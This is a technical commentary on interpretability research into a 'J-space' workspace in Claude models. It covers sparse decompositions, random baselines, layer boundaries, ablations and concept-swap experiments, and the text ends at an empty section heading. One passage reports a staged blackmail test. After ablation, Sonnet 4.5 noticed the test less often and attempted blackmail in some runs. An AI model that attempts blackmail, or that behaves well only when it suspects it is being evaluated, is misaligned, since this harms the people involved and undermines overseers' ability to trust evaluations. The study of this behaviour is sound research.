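This is negative if $p_2$ is less than $\rho p_1$, the overlap expected from the first vector alone. Such cases are rare among nearly perpendicular vectors but common among the vectors for spelling variants and synonyms. The appendix's equations would therefore make the J-space look closer to some activations than it is, although this doesn't affect the experiments.

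### When a sparse description is unique

With $k=1$, the activation $(1,1)$ has only one exact description in the three-word dictionary, 1.41 times "arachnid". Setting $k=2$ also allows "spider" plus "scorpion", and $k=3$ allows any mixture of the two descriptions. All of these descriptions give the same point, so the J-space component is fixed but its contents are ambiguous. The component itself can also be ambiguous. If "arachnid" is removed and $k=1$, the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally close to $(1,1)$, and a tiny change in the activation can determine which one is chosen.

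An overcomplete dictionary doesn't always have this problem. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) reviews classical results on recovering sparse sums. Up to a constant factor, $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover exactly every sum of $k$ vectors from a suitably chosen set of $m$. For $m=100{,}000$ and $k=25$, this expression is about 207, so a residual stream with several thousand dimensions could have plenty of room.

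This guarantee doesn't apply to the J-space. The theorem concerns a well-chosen set of vectors, while J-lens vectors include clusters for related words. It also assumes that the data are exact sparse sums, but in Claude the chosen vectors leave most of each activation unexplained. Gradient pursuit still returns 25 words, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

Garg and colleagues also note that the vector a model adds to represent a feature can differ from the vector used to read the feature back out. For example, suppose a model represents "spider" as $(1,0)$ and "web" as $(0.6,0.8)$. Inner products with $(1,-0.75)$ for "spider" and $(0,1.25)$ for "web" read both features without interference. An activation that contains only "web" scores 1 for "web" and 0 for "spider".

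A J-lens vector is a reading vector, because a word's score is the vector's inner product with the activation. But gradient pursuit uses these same vectors as building blocks. Rebuilding $(0.6,0.8)$ from the two reading vectors takes 1 times the "web" vector plus 0.6 times the "spider" vector, so the decomposition contains "spider" even though the concept is absent and its score is exactly 0. Nobody has established how far J-lens vectors differ from the vectors Claude uses to represent the same concepts, but the example shows that a sparse sum can include an absent concept that the ranked list correctly leaves out.

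### What random vectors can capture

A J-space component that captures a few per cent of an activation is only impressive if random vectors capture less. The following baseline is original arithmetic, not a published result. It assumes a random activation and 100,000 random vectors, all of length 1, in 4,096 dimensions. These numbers are similar to the vocabulary size and width of a mid-sized open model.

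The inner product of two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. Its square is the share of an activation's squared length that a dictionary vector captures, so a typical vector captures about 1/4096, or 0.02 per cent. But greedy selection picks the best of 100,000 vectors, and among that many normal variables, the largest is usually about 4.4 standard deviations above zero and the 25th largest about 3.5.

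To estimate the total for the best 25, let $n$ be the number of vectors, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\varphi$ the normal density. Let $t$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $k/n$. For $k=25$ and $n=100{,}000$, that probability is 0.00025 and $t\approx3.48$. The squares of the values above $t$ average $1+t\varphi(t)/(k/n)\approx14.0$, so the captured share is

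$$\frac{k}{d}\left(1+\frac{t\,\varphi(t)}{k/n}\right)\approx\frac{25}{4096}\times14.0\approx0.085$$

The selected vectors all point partly towards the activation, so they overlap slightly and capture a little less together than separately. Gradient pursuit roughly offsets this loss because it searches again after every step and can choose vectors that fit what remains of the activation. The result stays between about 8 and 9 per cent, so a dictionary unrelated to the model can capture roughly a twelfth of an activation that has no structure.

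The share is inversely proportional to the width of the model. The same formula gives these baselines:

| Dimensions | Share captured with 16 vectors | Share captured with 25 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 8,192 | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| 16,384 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The baseline also rises with $k$. At a width of 4,096, 100 random vectors capture more than a fifth of a random activation. A raw share therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the vocabulary size, the number of dimensions and $k$.

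### Why a fair baseline is harder

Real dictionaries and activations differ from random ones in several ways, some of which raise the baseline and some of which lower it. Near-duplicate vectors lower it. If the 100,000 vectors form 20,000 groups of five almost identical ones, there are only about 20,000 separate chances to match a random activation, and the best 25 distinct directions capture about 6.7 per cent instead of 8.5. Comparing such a dictionary with independent random vectors would make it look worse than it is. A rotated copy of the dictionary is a better control because it keeps the near-duplicates.

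Unevenness in the activations can raise the baseline much more. Suppose half of every activation's squared length lies along one shared direction, and every J-lens vector has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction but the vectors otherwise have nothing in common. When any 25 of them are chosen without looking at the activation and added together, their common part accumulates while their differences partly cancel. The sum can capture about 71 per cent of the shared half, or 36 per cent of the activation's squared length. Random vectors or a rotated dictionary would capture almost none of the shared half, so the J-lens vectors would do much better even though the words attached to them made no difference.

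A shared component needn't affect the model's output. Adding the same vector $u$ to every row of the unembedding changes all the scores for a given activation by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But it also changes every J-lens vector by $J_\ell^{\mathsf T}u$, which changes the sparse decomposition. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different J-spaces. Subtracting the average row from every row of the unembedding before building the dictionary would remove this ambiguity.

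A stricter test would subtract the average activation, then compare the J-lens vectors with random vectors that have the same average and covariance, so that both sets favour the same broad directions. If the J-lens vectors still fitted better, their advantage would have to come from something more specific than those broad directions. Gurnee and colleagues used a covariance-matched random baseline when they examined how sharply sparse autoencoder features pointed to particular words. For the J-space's occupancy and its share of the activations, they describe the control only as an equally large set of random directions.

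### The published figures against the baseline

Gurnee and colleagues call the number of J-lens vectors that beat random ones the J-space's occupancy. They also give the share of three kinds of vector that sparse sums capture. Only one of those shares takes random fits into account:

| Measurement | Vectors allowed | Result | Net of a random control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Varied | About 25 in the median case | Yes |
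| Share of an activation | Median occupancy at that layer | Never above 10% | Yes |
| Share of a concept vector | 16 | Median of 6–7% | No |
| Share of a probe for an unspoken step | 25 | Usually about 10–15% | No |

The definition of occupancy doesn't force it to be 25. At a width of 4,096, an activation could contain 200 nearly perpendicular J-lens vectors, each accounting for 0.5 per cent of its squared length, and all of them would exceed the random control. The procedure can also give an occupancy near zero, as it does in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. So an occupancy of 25 is a measured result, though it depends on the threshold set by the random control. At that width, the 25th random vector adds about 0.3 per cent, so a J-lens vector that adds 0.2 per cent isn't counted, even if later layers respond to it strongly.

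The J-space component can make up more than 10 per cent of an activation, because the published figure of at most 10 per cent is what remains after subtracting the share that random vectors capture. If J-lens vectors captured 18 per cent and random vectors captured 8.5, the published figure would be 9.5. The paper's methods section gives 10 per cent as the upper limit for the component without mentioning the subtraction. Anthropic's summary that the workspace accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity has the same problem.

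Subtraction can also remove too much. If all 25 vectors in the 18 per cent case correspond to concepts that the model really represents, none are chance matches and the full 18 per cent is genuine. If some are chance matches, the genuine share is below 18 per cent. The net figure is useful evidence that J-lens vectors fit better than random directions, but it doesn't measure the size of a compartment in the model.

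The concept vectors taken from "Tell me about" requests have a share of 6 to 7 per cent. For 16 vectors, that is barely above the random baseline of 5.8 per cent at a width of 4,096, but more than four times the baseline at a width of 16,384. The paper doesn't give Sonnet 4.5's width, so the share alone doesn't show whether the result exceeds chance. The result for the unspoken-step probes is clearer, because their share of 10 to 15 per cent is above the 25-vector baseline at all three widths in the table. Both kinds of vector come from subtracting averages, which should remove much of any component common to all activations.

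The chosen words are a better test than the captured share. If the selection were random, the token for the concept itself would be among 16 choices from 100,000 in about one case in 6,250. A sparse sum for France that includes "France" is therefore informative even if it captures no larger a share than chance would. It would help to know how often the concept's own token is chosen. The researchers don't assume that it always is, because when they held fixed the J-lens vectors belonging to a probe's component, they added the vector for the concept's name if it wasn't already among them. The effects of swapping the component are further evidence, and they don't depend on the component being large.

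### Why 25 vectors aren't 25 concepts

Using the same $k$ for every activation is an assumption about the model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption in sparse autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input, which amounts to finding the nearest set of weights with no negative values and at most $k$ positive ones. A J-space decomposition restricts its weights in the same way, but it has a fixed dictionary and looks for the nearest activation instead of the nearest set of weights.

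Hindupur and colleagues argue that TopK handles concepts badly when they need different numbers of dimensions. They cite earlier work in which the truth of a statement corresponds to a single direction, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane. In experiments on artificial data and real activations, they found that autoencoders missed concepts whose arrangement didn't fit the autoencoders' assumptions. In the J-space, a point on the circle between Monday and Tuesday might need the vectors for both days, so counting active vectors would give two items for one position.

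A fixed $k$ also makes the algorithm choose the same number of vectors however many concepts an activation contains. If an activation contains three concepts with J-lens vectors and $k$ is 25, the algorithm will usually find 22 more vectors that improve the fit by chance. If the activation contains 60 such concepts, the algorithm leaves out at least 35. Occupancy avoids this problem because the number of vectors can vary, but the component that researchers remove or swap in experiments usually has a fixed $k$.

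A single broad concept can raise the occupancy. Suppose the model represents "animal" along one direction that accounts for a tenth of an activation's squared length, and the vector for each animal has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction. If the dictionary has no good vector for "animal", the first animal's vector captures 3.6 per cent of the activation, and the next four add about 1.7, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.45 per cent. At a width of 4,096, each of these five captures more than the corresponding random vector, but the sixth, at 0.34 per cent, doesn't. The concept therefore counts as five active vectors, and five such concepts would give an occupancy of 25.

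This may be what happens when Claude reads a list. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which had appeared in the text. After it had read eight animal names, animal names dominated the readout, including ones it hadn't read. The words in the readout didn't correspond to separate memories of the words in the text.

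The same explanation fits the experiment with longer lists. When the words were unrelated, about six were present in the readout at a time, mostly the latest ones, and that number stayed flat as the list grew. When the words came from a single category, nearly all 80 were present. A single "animal" direction can account for this because it has a positive inner product with the vector for every animal, including those the model hasn't read yet.

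The figure of 80 also depends on combining layers. The top 25 at one layer contains at most 25 words, so reaching 80 requires different words from different layers. A separate analysis of a single layer showed the same contrast between related and unrelated lists, with lower counts.

When the researchers put several categories in one list, the contents of the readout changed quickly. After eight animals, a single colour made the readout mostly colours. In lists with four blocks of 20 related words, each category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Within a category, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so they were cleared by a new topic rather than by the number of words that had passed.

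### A limit on use or a limit on capacity

The limit of 25 vectors in a decomposition is imposed rather than observed. The evidence that few unrelated concepts are active at once is better, because it comes from the ranked list, which doesn't involve a sparse sum. The ranked list is also limited to 25 entries, but only one or two unrelated words appear at a single layer, far fewer than the limit allows.

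However, the list experiment measures how many concepts the model keeps active at each comma, which may be far fewer than it could hold. A model that reads a list without having to do anything with it has little need to keep every word active, because attention can retrieve information from an earlier word's position if it is needed later. Gurnee and colleagues make this point when they compare language models with human working memory, which has no such exact record to consult.

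A drop in the model's performance when it had to use more concepts at once would be stronger evidence of a capacity limit. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes an informal experiment in which the model's ability to report concepts improved smoothly as the "J-rank" increased. If that rank corresponds to $k$, the result suggests that 25 isn't a natural boundary, but one informal report is weak evidence.

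The best evidence that contents compete comes from a test with two simultaneous tasks. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one subject was in the lens's top ten, the other was there too 46 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent in a control that compared separate prompts with one subject each, so the two subjects barely interfered. When the researchers replaced one subject with the problem $3^2-2$, the remaining subject and the answer shared a token only 9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent in the control. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had only the problem to solve. Two subjects often shared the top ten, so the length of the list doesn't explain why a subject and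 an answer rarely did. The limit seems to depend more on what the model is doing with a concept than on how many concepts there are.

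## Whether the layer range belongs to the model or to the lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues count list words, remove sets of vectors and average scores over the workspace layers, which run from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. Many of the paper's other results depend on these boundaries, so it matters whether they come from the model or from the lens.

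The boundaries are also approximate. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through the model. Because neighbouring samples are about four points apart, a change first visible at 38 could have begun anywhere after 33. The researchers say this sampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In some models the transition is more gradual, or the middle range contains smaller blocks.

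### Five statistics from the lens

To compare the lens's word vectors at different layers, the researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of words at a layer, such as "spider" with "spiders" and "spider" with "franc". In its standard form, CKA is the cosine similarity between two layers' tables after centring:

$$\text{CKA}(\ell,m)=\frac{\langle K_\ell,\,K_m\rangle}{\lVert K_\ell\rVert\,\lVert K_m\rVert}$$

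The score is 1 if both layers arrange the words in the same way, even if one layer's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's. The researchers found three blocks of similar layers: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle and a short stretch at the end. Neighbouring layers should score high in any network, because their Jacobians share almost all of the remaining computation. But if the arrangement changed steadily with depth, similarity would fall with distance without forming separate blocks.

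They also measured four other properties at each layer:

- Next-token accuracy is how often the lens's top words include the token that the model itself ranks first.
- Excess kurtosis shows how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. It is 0 for a normal distribution, and about 2.2 if 25 of 100,000 words score ten standard deviations above the others.
- Persistence is how often the lens's top word stays on top at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions.
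- Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among the word vectors.

| Statistic | Before about 38 | About 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of words (CKA) | One block | A second, long block | A third, short block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
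| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Effective dimension | Small | Most of the residual stream | Rises a little more |

The researchers interpret the early change as the point where meaningful content appears. They call the layers after the late change "motor" layers, because the vectors there drive the next word instead of holding intermediate results.

### Why the statistics agree

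All five statistics use the lens's vectors or readouts, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the model changes at these depths. Some of the changes also follow from one another. At the layer where the Jacobian calculation ends, the input and output are the same activations, so $J$ is the identity and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Near the end of any transformer, trained or not, the lens's top word must therefore approach the model's prediction. Persistence then falls, because the predicted word usually changes from one position to the next. The word vectors also approach the rows of the unembedding, which explains the last rise in dimension. Only the depth at which these changes begin can be evidence about a particular model.

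The early changes are linked too, because most of the variation among the J-lens vectors in the early layers lies in a small subspace. Suppose 100,000 word vectors of equal length are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. For any activation with a component in that plane, about 4,500 words score within 1 per cent of the top word, and the scores have an excess kurtosis of −1.5. Such a lens can't single out a few words, so its flat readouts aren't additional evidence that the layer is empty. It also can't detect anything in the activation that lies outside the plane.

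A small subspace can arise even without a boundary in the model. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow and colleagues give each direction a growth exponent $\chi$, so that the $T$ remaining layers multiply a push along it by $e^{T\chi}$. Small differences between directions therefore compound with distance from the output. If every layer lengthens a push in one direction by 5 per cent and shortens a push in another by 5 per cent, the ratio between them is about 400 after 60 layers but less than 3 after 10. A few directions would then dominate the lens in early layers even though every layer did the same thing. Compounding could explain why the early lens has so few dimensions, but it doesn't explain the boundary. It would make the effective dimension rise gradually, whereas in Sonnet 4.5 the dimension rises sharply near layer 38.

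### The early layers

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of readable content in the first third of the model. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, because such content takes several layers to form. Or the content may be there in a form the lens can't read, because the averaged Jacobian has to relate these layers to a distant output. They say they don't know which explanation is correct and that the block structure fits both.

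An activation can encode information even when the lens's readout is empty. At the word "France", the first activations encode that token, yet the lens doesn't rank "France" highly in the very early layers. The lens may be failing, or the activations may encode the word without yet disposing the model to output it. The choice between these explanations depends partly on what "verbalizable" means.

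Results from other models partly support the idea that the lens fails. The R-lens found "Japan" 12 layers before the J-lens did, and a different target produced working lenses for Ouro's early loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* points out that such failures can still carry information about the architecture, because the lens isn't fitted to a decoding objective.

Researchers could also change the target in an ordinary transformer by computing a Jacobian from layer 20 to layer 50 and reading the result with layer 50's word vectors. If concept names appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answers, the early layers would hold content that the standard lens misses. If nothing appeared, it would be more likely that the content forms later, although a linear readout could still miss content in the early layers.

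### The late boundary

In the citrus-fruit trial, the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers at the "ook" in "crookedly". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write. The late boundary is easy to see in this example, but Gurnee and colleagues drew it after looking at the lens's statistics and the model's output, and they call their judgment "somewhat post-hoc". They also have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from a motor one.

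The distinction is much less clear when the model is about to say what it is thinking of. In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer" at the last workspace layer. This could be the sport the model had in mind, the word it was about to say, or both. Across 14 categories, the lens's ranking of possible answers matched the model's output scores more closely towards the end of the range. The researchers also note that the predicted next token sometimes appears in the middle layers. Preparation for output therefore seems to increase gradually rather than start at layer 92.

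For SAE features, the researchers use a criterion that doesn't depend on depth. They call a feature motor if, in the passages that activate it most strongly, the actual next token is among the feature's top ten lens words more than 10 per cent of the time. A similar rule for J-lens vectors could separate the two roles within a single layer, though researchers would still have to choose the cut-off.

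### Blended country names

To check whether the model itself changes near layer 38, Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input embeddings:

$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries with single-token names and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation $h(\alpha)$ had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

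$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\langle h(\alpha)-h(0),\;h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

By definition, this share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, but the definition doesn't determine its value for blends of the two. If the activation preserved the blend, the share would equal $\alpha$.

In the early layers, the share roughly followed the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as the blend changed. For example, if the switch came at $\alpha=0.5$, a blend with 45 per cent country A would have a share of about 0.45 in an early layer but near 0 in a middle one.

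For each pair, the researchers also looked at individual prompts using the blend that was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, most were near 0 or 1, so one country usually dominated, though which one varied by sentence.

The change was less abrupt than the figure of 38 suggests. The researchers measured the transition width, the change in $\alpha$ needed to move the share from 10 to 90 per cent. This width would be 0.8 if the share equalled $\alpha$. It fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, a span of a fifth of the model's depth. They also measured it separately for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors and for the remainder after removing the top 16 J-lens vectors. The J-lens part had a narrower transition and reached its minimum width at an earlier layer. About halfway through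 the model, the J-lens part was clearly split between the two countries, while many of the shares for the remainder were still near 0.5.

A sharp switch can also build up gradually even if every layer does the same thing. If each layer replaces the share $s$ with $3s^2-2s^3$, which pushes values away from 0.5, the transition width falls from 0.8 to about 0.6 after one layer, 0.3 after three and 0.13 after five. In Sonnet 4.5, however, the steep narrowing was concentrated between layers 21 and 42 instead of starting at the first layer. This is better evidence of a change in the model than the sharpness of the curves at layer 38.

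The experiment supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 resolves an ambiguous word around this depth. It provides much less support for the claim that a workspace begins there, because the part of the activation outside the J-space went through the same transition. A model that identifies a word before using it would produce this pattern with or without a workspace. The test was also limited to the position of the name and to country names, the category in which J-lens swaps work best. An unspoken intermediate step such as "Mars" might form at a different depth. The result doesn't support the late boundary either, because the switch remained similarly sharp to the end of the model.

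In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a related test, which was to show a model an image at different levels of contrast and see whether J-space representations switch on at a threshold while earlier layers respond steadily. Global workspace theory predicts such "ignition", in which a stimulus that reaches awareness triggers a sudden, self-amplifying burst of brain activity after about 250 milliseconds, while the response to a weaker stimulus quickly dies away. The Anthropic team added the analysis of blended names after the first draft of the commentary. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge that this analysis shows a rapid change to an all-or-none representation, but still write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

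The blended names don't quite provide the proposed test. Changing $\alpha$ alters which country the input favours rather than how strong the input is, and the activation usually ends up near one of the two. In the brain, a stimulus below the threshold doesn't enter the workspace. A closer test would be to gradually fade one country's embedding into an uninformative average and check whether that country's name suddenly disappears from the J-space.

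### Other evidence for stages of depth

Other research suggests that the middle of a language model differs from its ends. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who gradually changed a model's input from one example to another. Representations in the middle layers stayed nearly constant during parts of this process and then changed suddenly. This supports the country-name result without using a lens, but it doesn't show what the model does with a representation once it has settled.

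The work of Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, which the paper also cites, is a more relevant comparison for the late boundary. They measured synergy (information that several parts of a model carry only in combination) and redundancy (information that the parts duplicate). They found a synergistic core in the middle layers, with more redundant layers before and after it. This is evidence of a change at both ends of the core, but a middle stage that combines information could exist even if the J-space isn't what it contains.

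Gurnee and colleagues found another sign of a transition in the model's weights. Each neuron in the blocks that process positions separately writes its output along a particular direction. At the start of the workspace layers, these directions connected to the attention weights moderately more selectively than random directions did, but the effect soon disappeared. The calculation uses neither a lens nor a dictionary, so it is independent evidence that something changes near layer 38. However, the effect is too brief to identify a range covering half the model.

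The three lenses also agree with one another to different degrees at different depths. For each pair of lenses, the researchers compared the directions of the two vectors for the same word, the full readouts, and how often the top word was the same. They found four ranges:

- Up to layer 33, no two lenses agreed in their readouts. The J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses.
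- Between about 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely had the same top word.
- Between about 62 and 92, the readouts of the J-lens and the logit lens steadily converged, while the tuned lens kept returning the model's eventual output.
- In the last few layers, all three agreed.

The researchers say these ranges line up with the workspace boundaries. The lenses' agreement at the end follows largely from their design, because all three become predictors of the next token. The failures in the early layers are more informative. The logit lens is also noisy there, and averaging can't explain that because it doesn't use a Jacobian. But it relies on the early layers already using the unembedding's coordinates, so it may fail for a different reason. The J-lens vectors also turned towards those of the logit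 lens gradually, over about 20 points of depth.

### Moving the range

If the boundaries reflect how the model works, removing J-space content should have different effects at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues tested light, medium and heavy removal, which differ in the range of layers affected. At each token position, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They skipped the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely outputs, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning without stopping it from saying its answer.

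The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the two-hop questions correctly. Ablation reduced its accuracy significantly, and heavy ablation brought it close to zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Across a set of 14 tasks, the effects varied widely:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd-one-out, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability |
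| Fell well below the score of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-hop questions, translation, writing sonnets |

Ablation also hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

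These results show that some tasks depend on the removed content much more than others, but they don't locate the boundaries of the layer range. A heavier setting may have a larger effect because it removes more, not because it reaches a critical layer. Extending the ablation to the early layers wouldn't be a fair test either, because the J-lens vectors there share a small subspace. Removing ten of them could leave most of the activation untouched even if the model was using it.

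A more informative test moves the range of layers while keeping its width nearly constant. Gurnee and colleagues did this with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one, and removed the vector for "France" from layers 38 to 54 or from layers 75 to 92. The full test had 63 items.

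Removing the vector from the later range made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or to avoid naming it. Removing the vector from the earlier range hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but it made the model about five times as likely to name it when told not to. An equally large change along the vector for another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect.

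The vector for "France" seems to help the model keep the word out of its answer at one depth and promote it at another, so findings from one part of the workspace layers may not hold in the rest. In the later workspace layers, the vector already acts much like the motor representations that the researchers place after layer 92.

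## What the intervention experiments prove

Removing the vector for "France" can change an answer simply because the model has lost information. Replacing it with the vector for another country is a stricter test, because a researcher can predict which new answer the model should give if it treats the vector as information about a country.

### How a swap works

To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues place the vectors for the source word $s$ and the target word $t$ side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$. They use its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ to find the weights $c=(c_s,c_t)$ with which the two vectors best fit the activation $h$, and then exchange those weights:

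$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns $(c_s,c_t)$ into $(c_t,c_s)$. Everything in the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler form:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+(c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s)$$

Suppose the vector for "spider" is $(1,0,0)$, the vector for "ant" is $(0.6,0.8,0)$ and the activation is $(2.3,0.4,5)$. The weights are 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". Swapping them changes the activation to $(1.7,1.6,5)$. The third coordinate, which stands for everything else the model represents, is still 5.

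The simpler form also shows why swaps of weakly present words tend to fail. If the activation contains little of either word, $c_s-c_t$ is close to zero and the swap barely changes the activation.

In the prompt about web-spinning animals, the researchers made this exchange at every token position to turn the answer from "8" into "6".

### Effects that follow from the definition

Some success is guaranteed. To first order, and on average over contexts, a swap raises the target word's score relative to the source word's by

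$$(c_s-c_t)\,\lVert v_t-v_s\rVert^2$$

This is positive whenever the activation contains more of the source than of the target. Yan and colleagues similarly describe the J-lens as a first-order causal map from activations to expected future readouts.

In the test where Sonnet 4.5 named "Soccer" as the sport it had in mind, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the substituted word rose from outside the top ten into the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials. This rate shows that the first-order approximation holds up well for large changes on particular prompts, but it is little evidence about whether the model reasons with these vectors.

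A model's reports can be easier to control than its reasoning. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes a rerun of these experiments on three other models. Swaps changed the reported word in 69, 80 and 98 per cent of trials. In the same three models, swapping an unspoken intermediate concept changed the answer in 52, 29 and 6 per cent, so the model with the most easily controlled reports had the reasoning that responded least. The comparison is rough because the models may also differ in how well they handle such questions without intervention.

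*A Bag of Concepts?* reports a similar split. On two of three models, steering along workspace directions changed what the model said about who did what to whom, but intervening on the same directions had no detectable effect on how the models assigned those roles. An insensitive test is unlikely to explain the missing effect, because the positive controls detected causal effects where they existed.

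Output-directed vectors affect a model's words by construction, and those words can in turn affect its behaviour. In the staged blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 28 words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so the missing sentences might explain the blackmail. Nanda raises this possibility in his commentary but still expects some direct effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't write that it was being tested. At the modified model's rate of 7 per cent, about four attempts would be expected in those runs. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because all the runs came from six prompts.

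### Unspoken steps

The definition explains much less of a swap's success when the measured output is a different word from the one swapped in. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 50 two-hop questions, which require the model to work out an unstated concept and then recall a fact about it. They replaced the concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 questions, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 40 to 67 per cent for Haiku and 56 to 81 per cent for the other two, so the difference between Haiku and the others may be due to chance.

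One experiment tested planning in a rhyming couplet. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The vector for "light" promotes the word "light", but the model also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", which suggests that it was choosing words to suit the planned rhyme.

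In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt told it whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad and asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these contents between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. The reversal is hard to attribute to the words themselves, because "switch" has no general connection with the letter B and would have meant A if the previous choice had been B.

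### Whether the intermediate vector contains the answer

The spider swap could work without any reasoning step. Suppose the vector for "spider" overlaps a little with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the vector for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also replace a little of the "8" vector with the "6" vector, and the model could output "6" without retrieving any fact about ants.

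Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the intermediate vectors worked only because they contained the answers. They swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the vectors worked only for that reason, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This gap is about four of the 25 sampled layers, so coarse sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

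Nanda considers a related explanation for questions about countries, in which the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a general French component that the model combines with a separate "capital city" component from the question. The model would then find Paris without representing France as an intermediate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the same layers. Nanda thinks the results on Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence against this, but when his team repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts. The timing result is therefore stronger evidence for a reasoning step in Sonnet 4.5 than for one in every model or on every question.

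### One vector and many questions

If the model has a common format for concepts, a single vector for a concept should work across different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with swaps in four categories of concept. When they replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the correct answer for China each time.

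Only 76 of the 192 swaps across the four categories succeeded. In most failures, the model still gave its original answer, but the expected answer had often moved up the ranking. This suggests that the vectors pointed in a useful direction but the swap was too weak, which fits the better results at double strength.

Countries account for 42 of the 76 successes at normal strength. Months and animals account for the other 34, in 96 trials, and number words account for none. The evidence for a format that many processes read therefore comes largely from countries. The trials are also not fully independent, because each category used only four concepts.

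The model could also give the right answers in the country experiments without any circuit looking up a fact about China. If the vector for "China" overlaps with those for "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", the swap promotes all of these words at once, and the model outputs whichever one fits the question. The timing test on two-hop questions makes this explanation less likely, but a direct test would remove the answer words' directions from the "China" vector before the swap.

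### The J-space component and the rest

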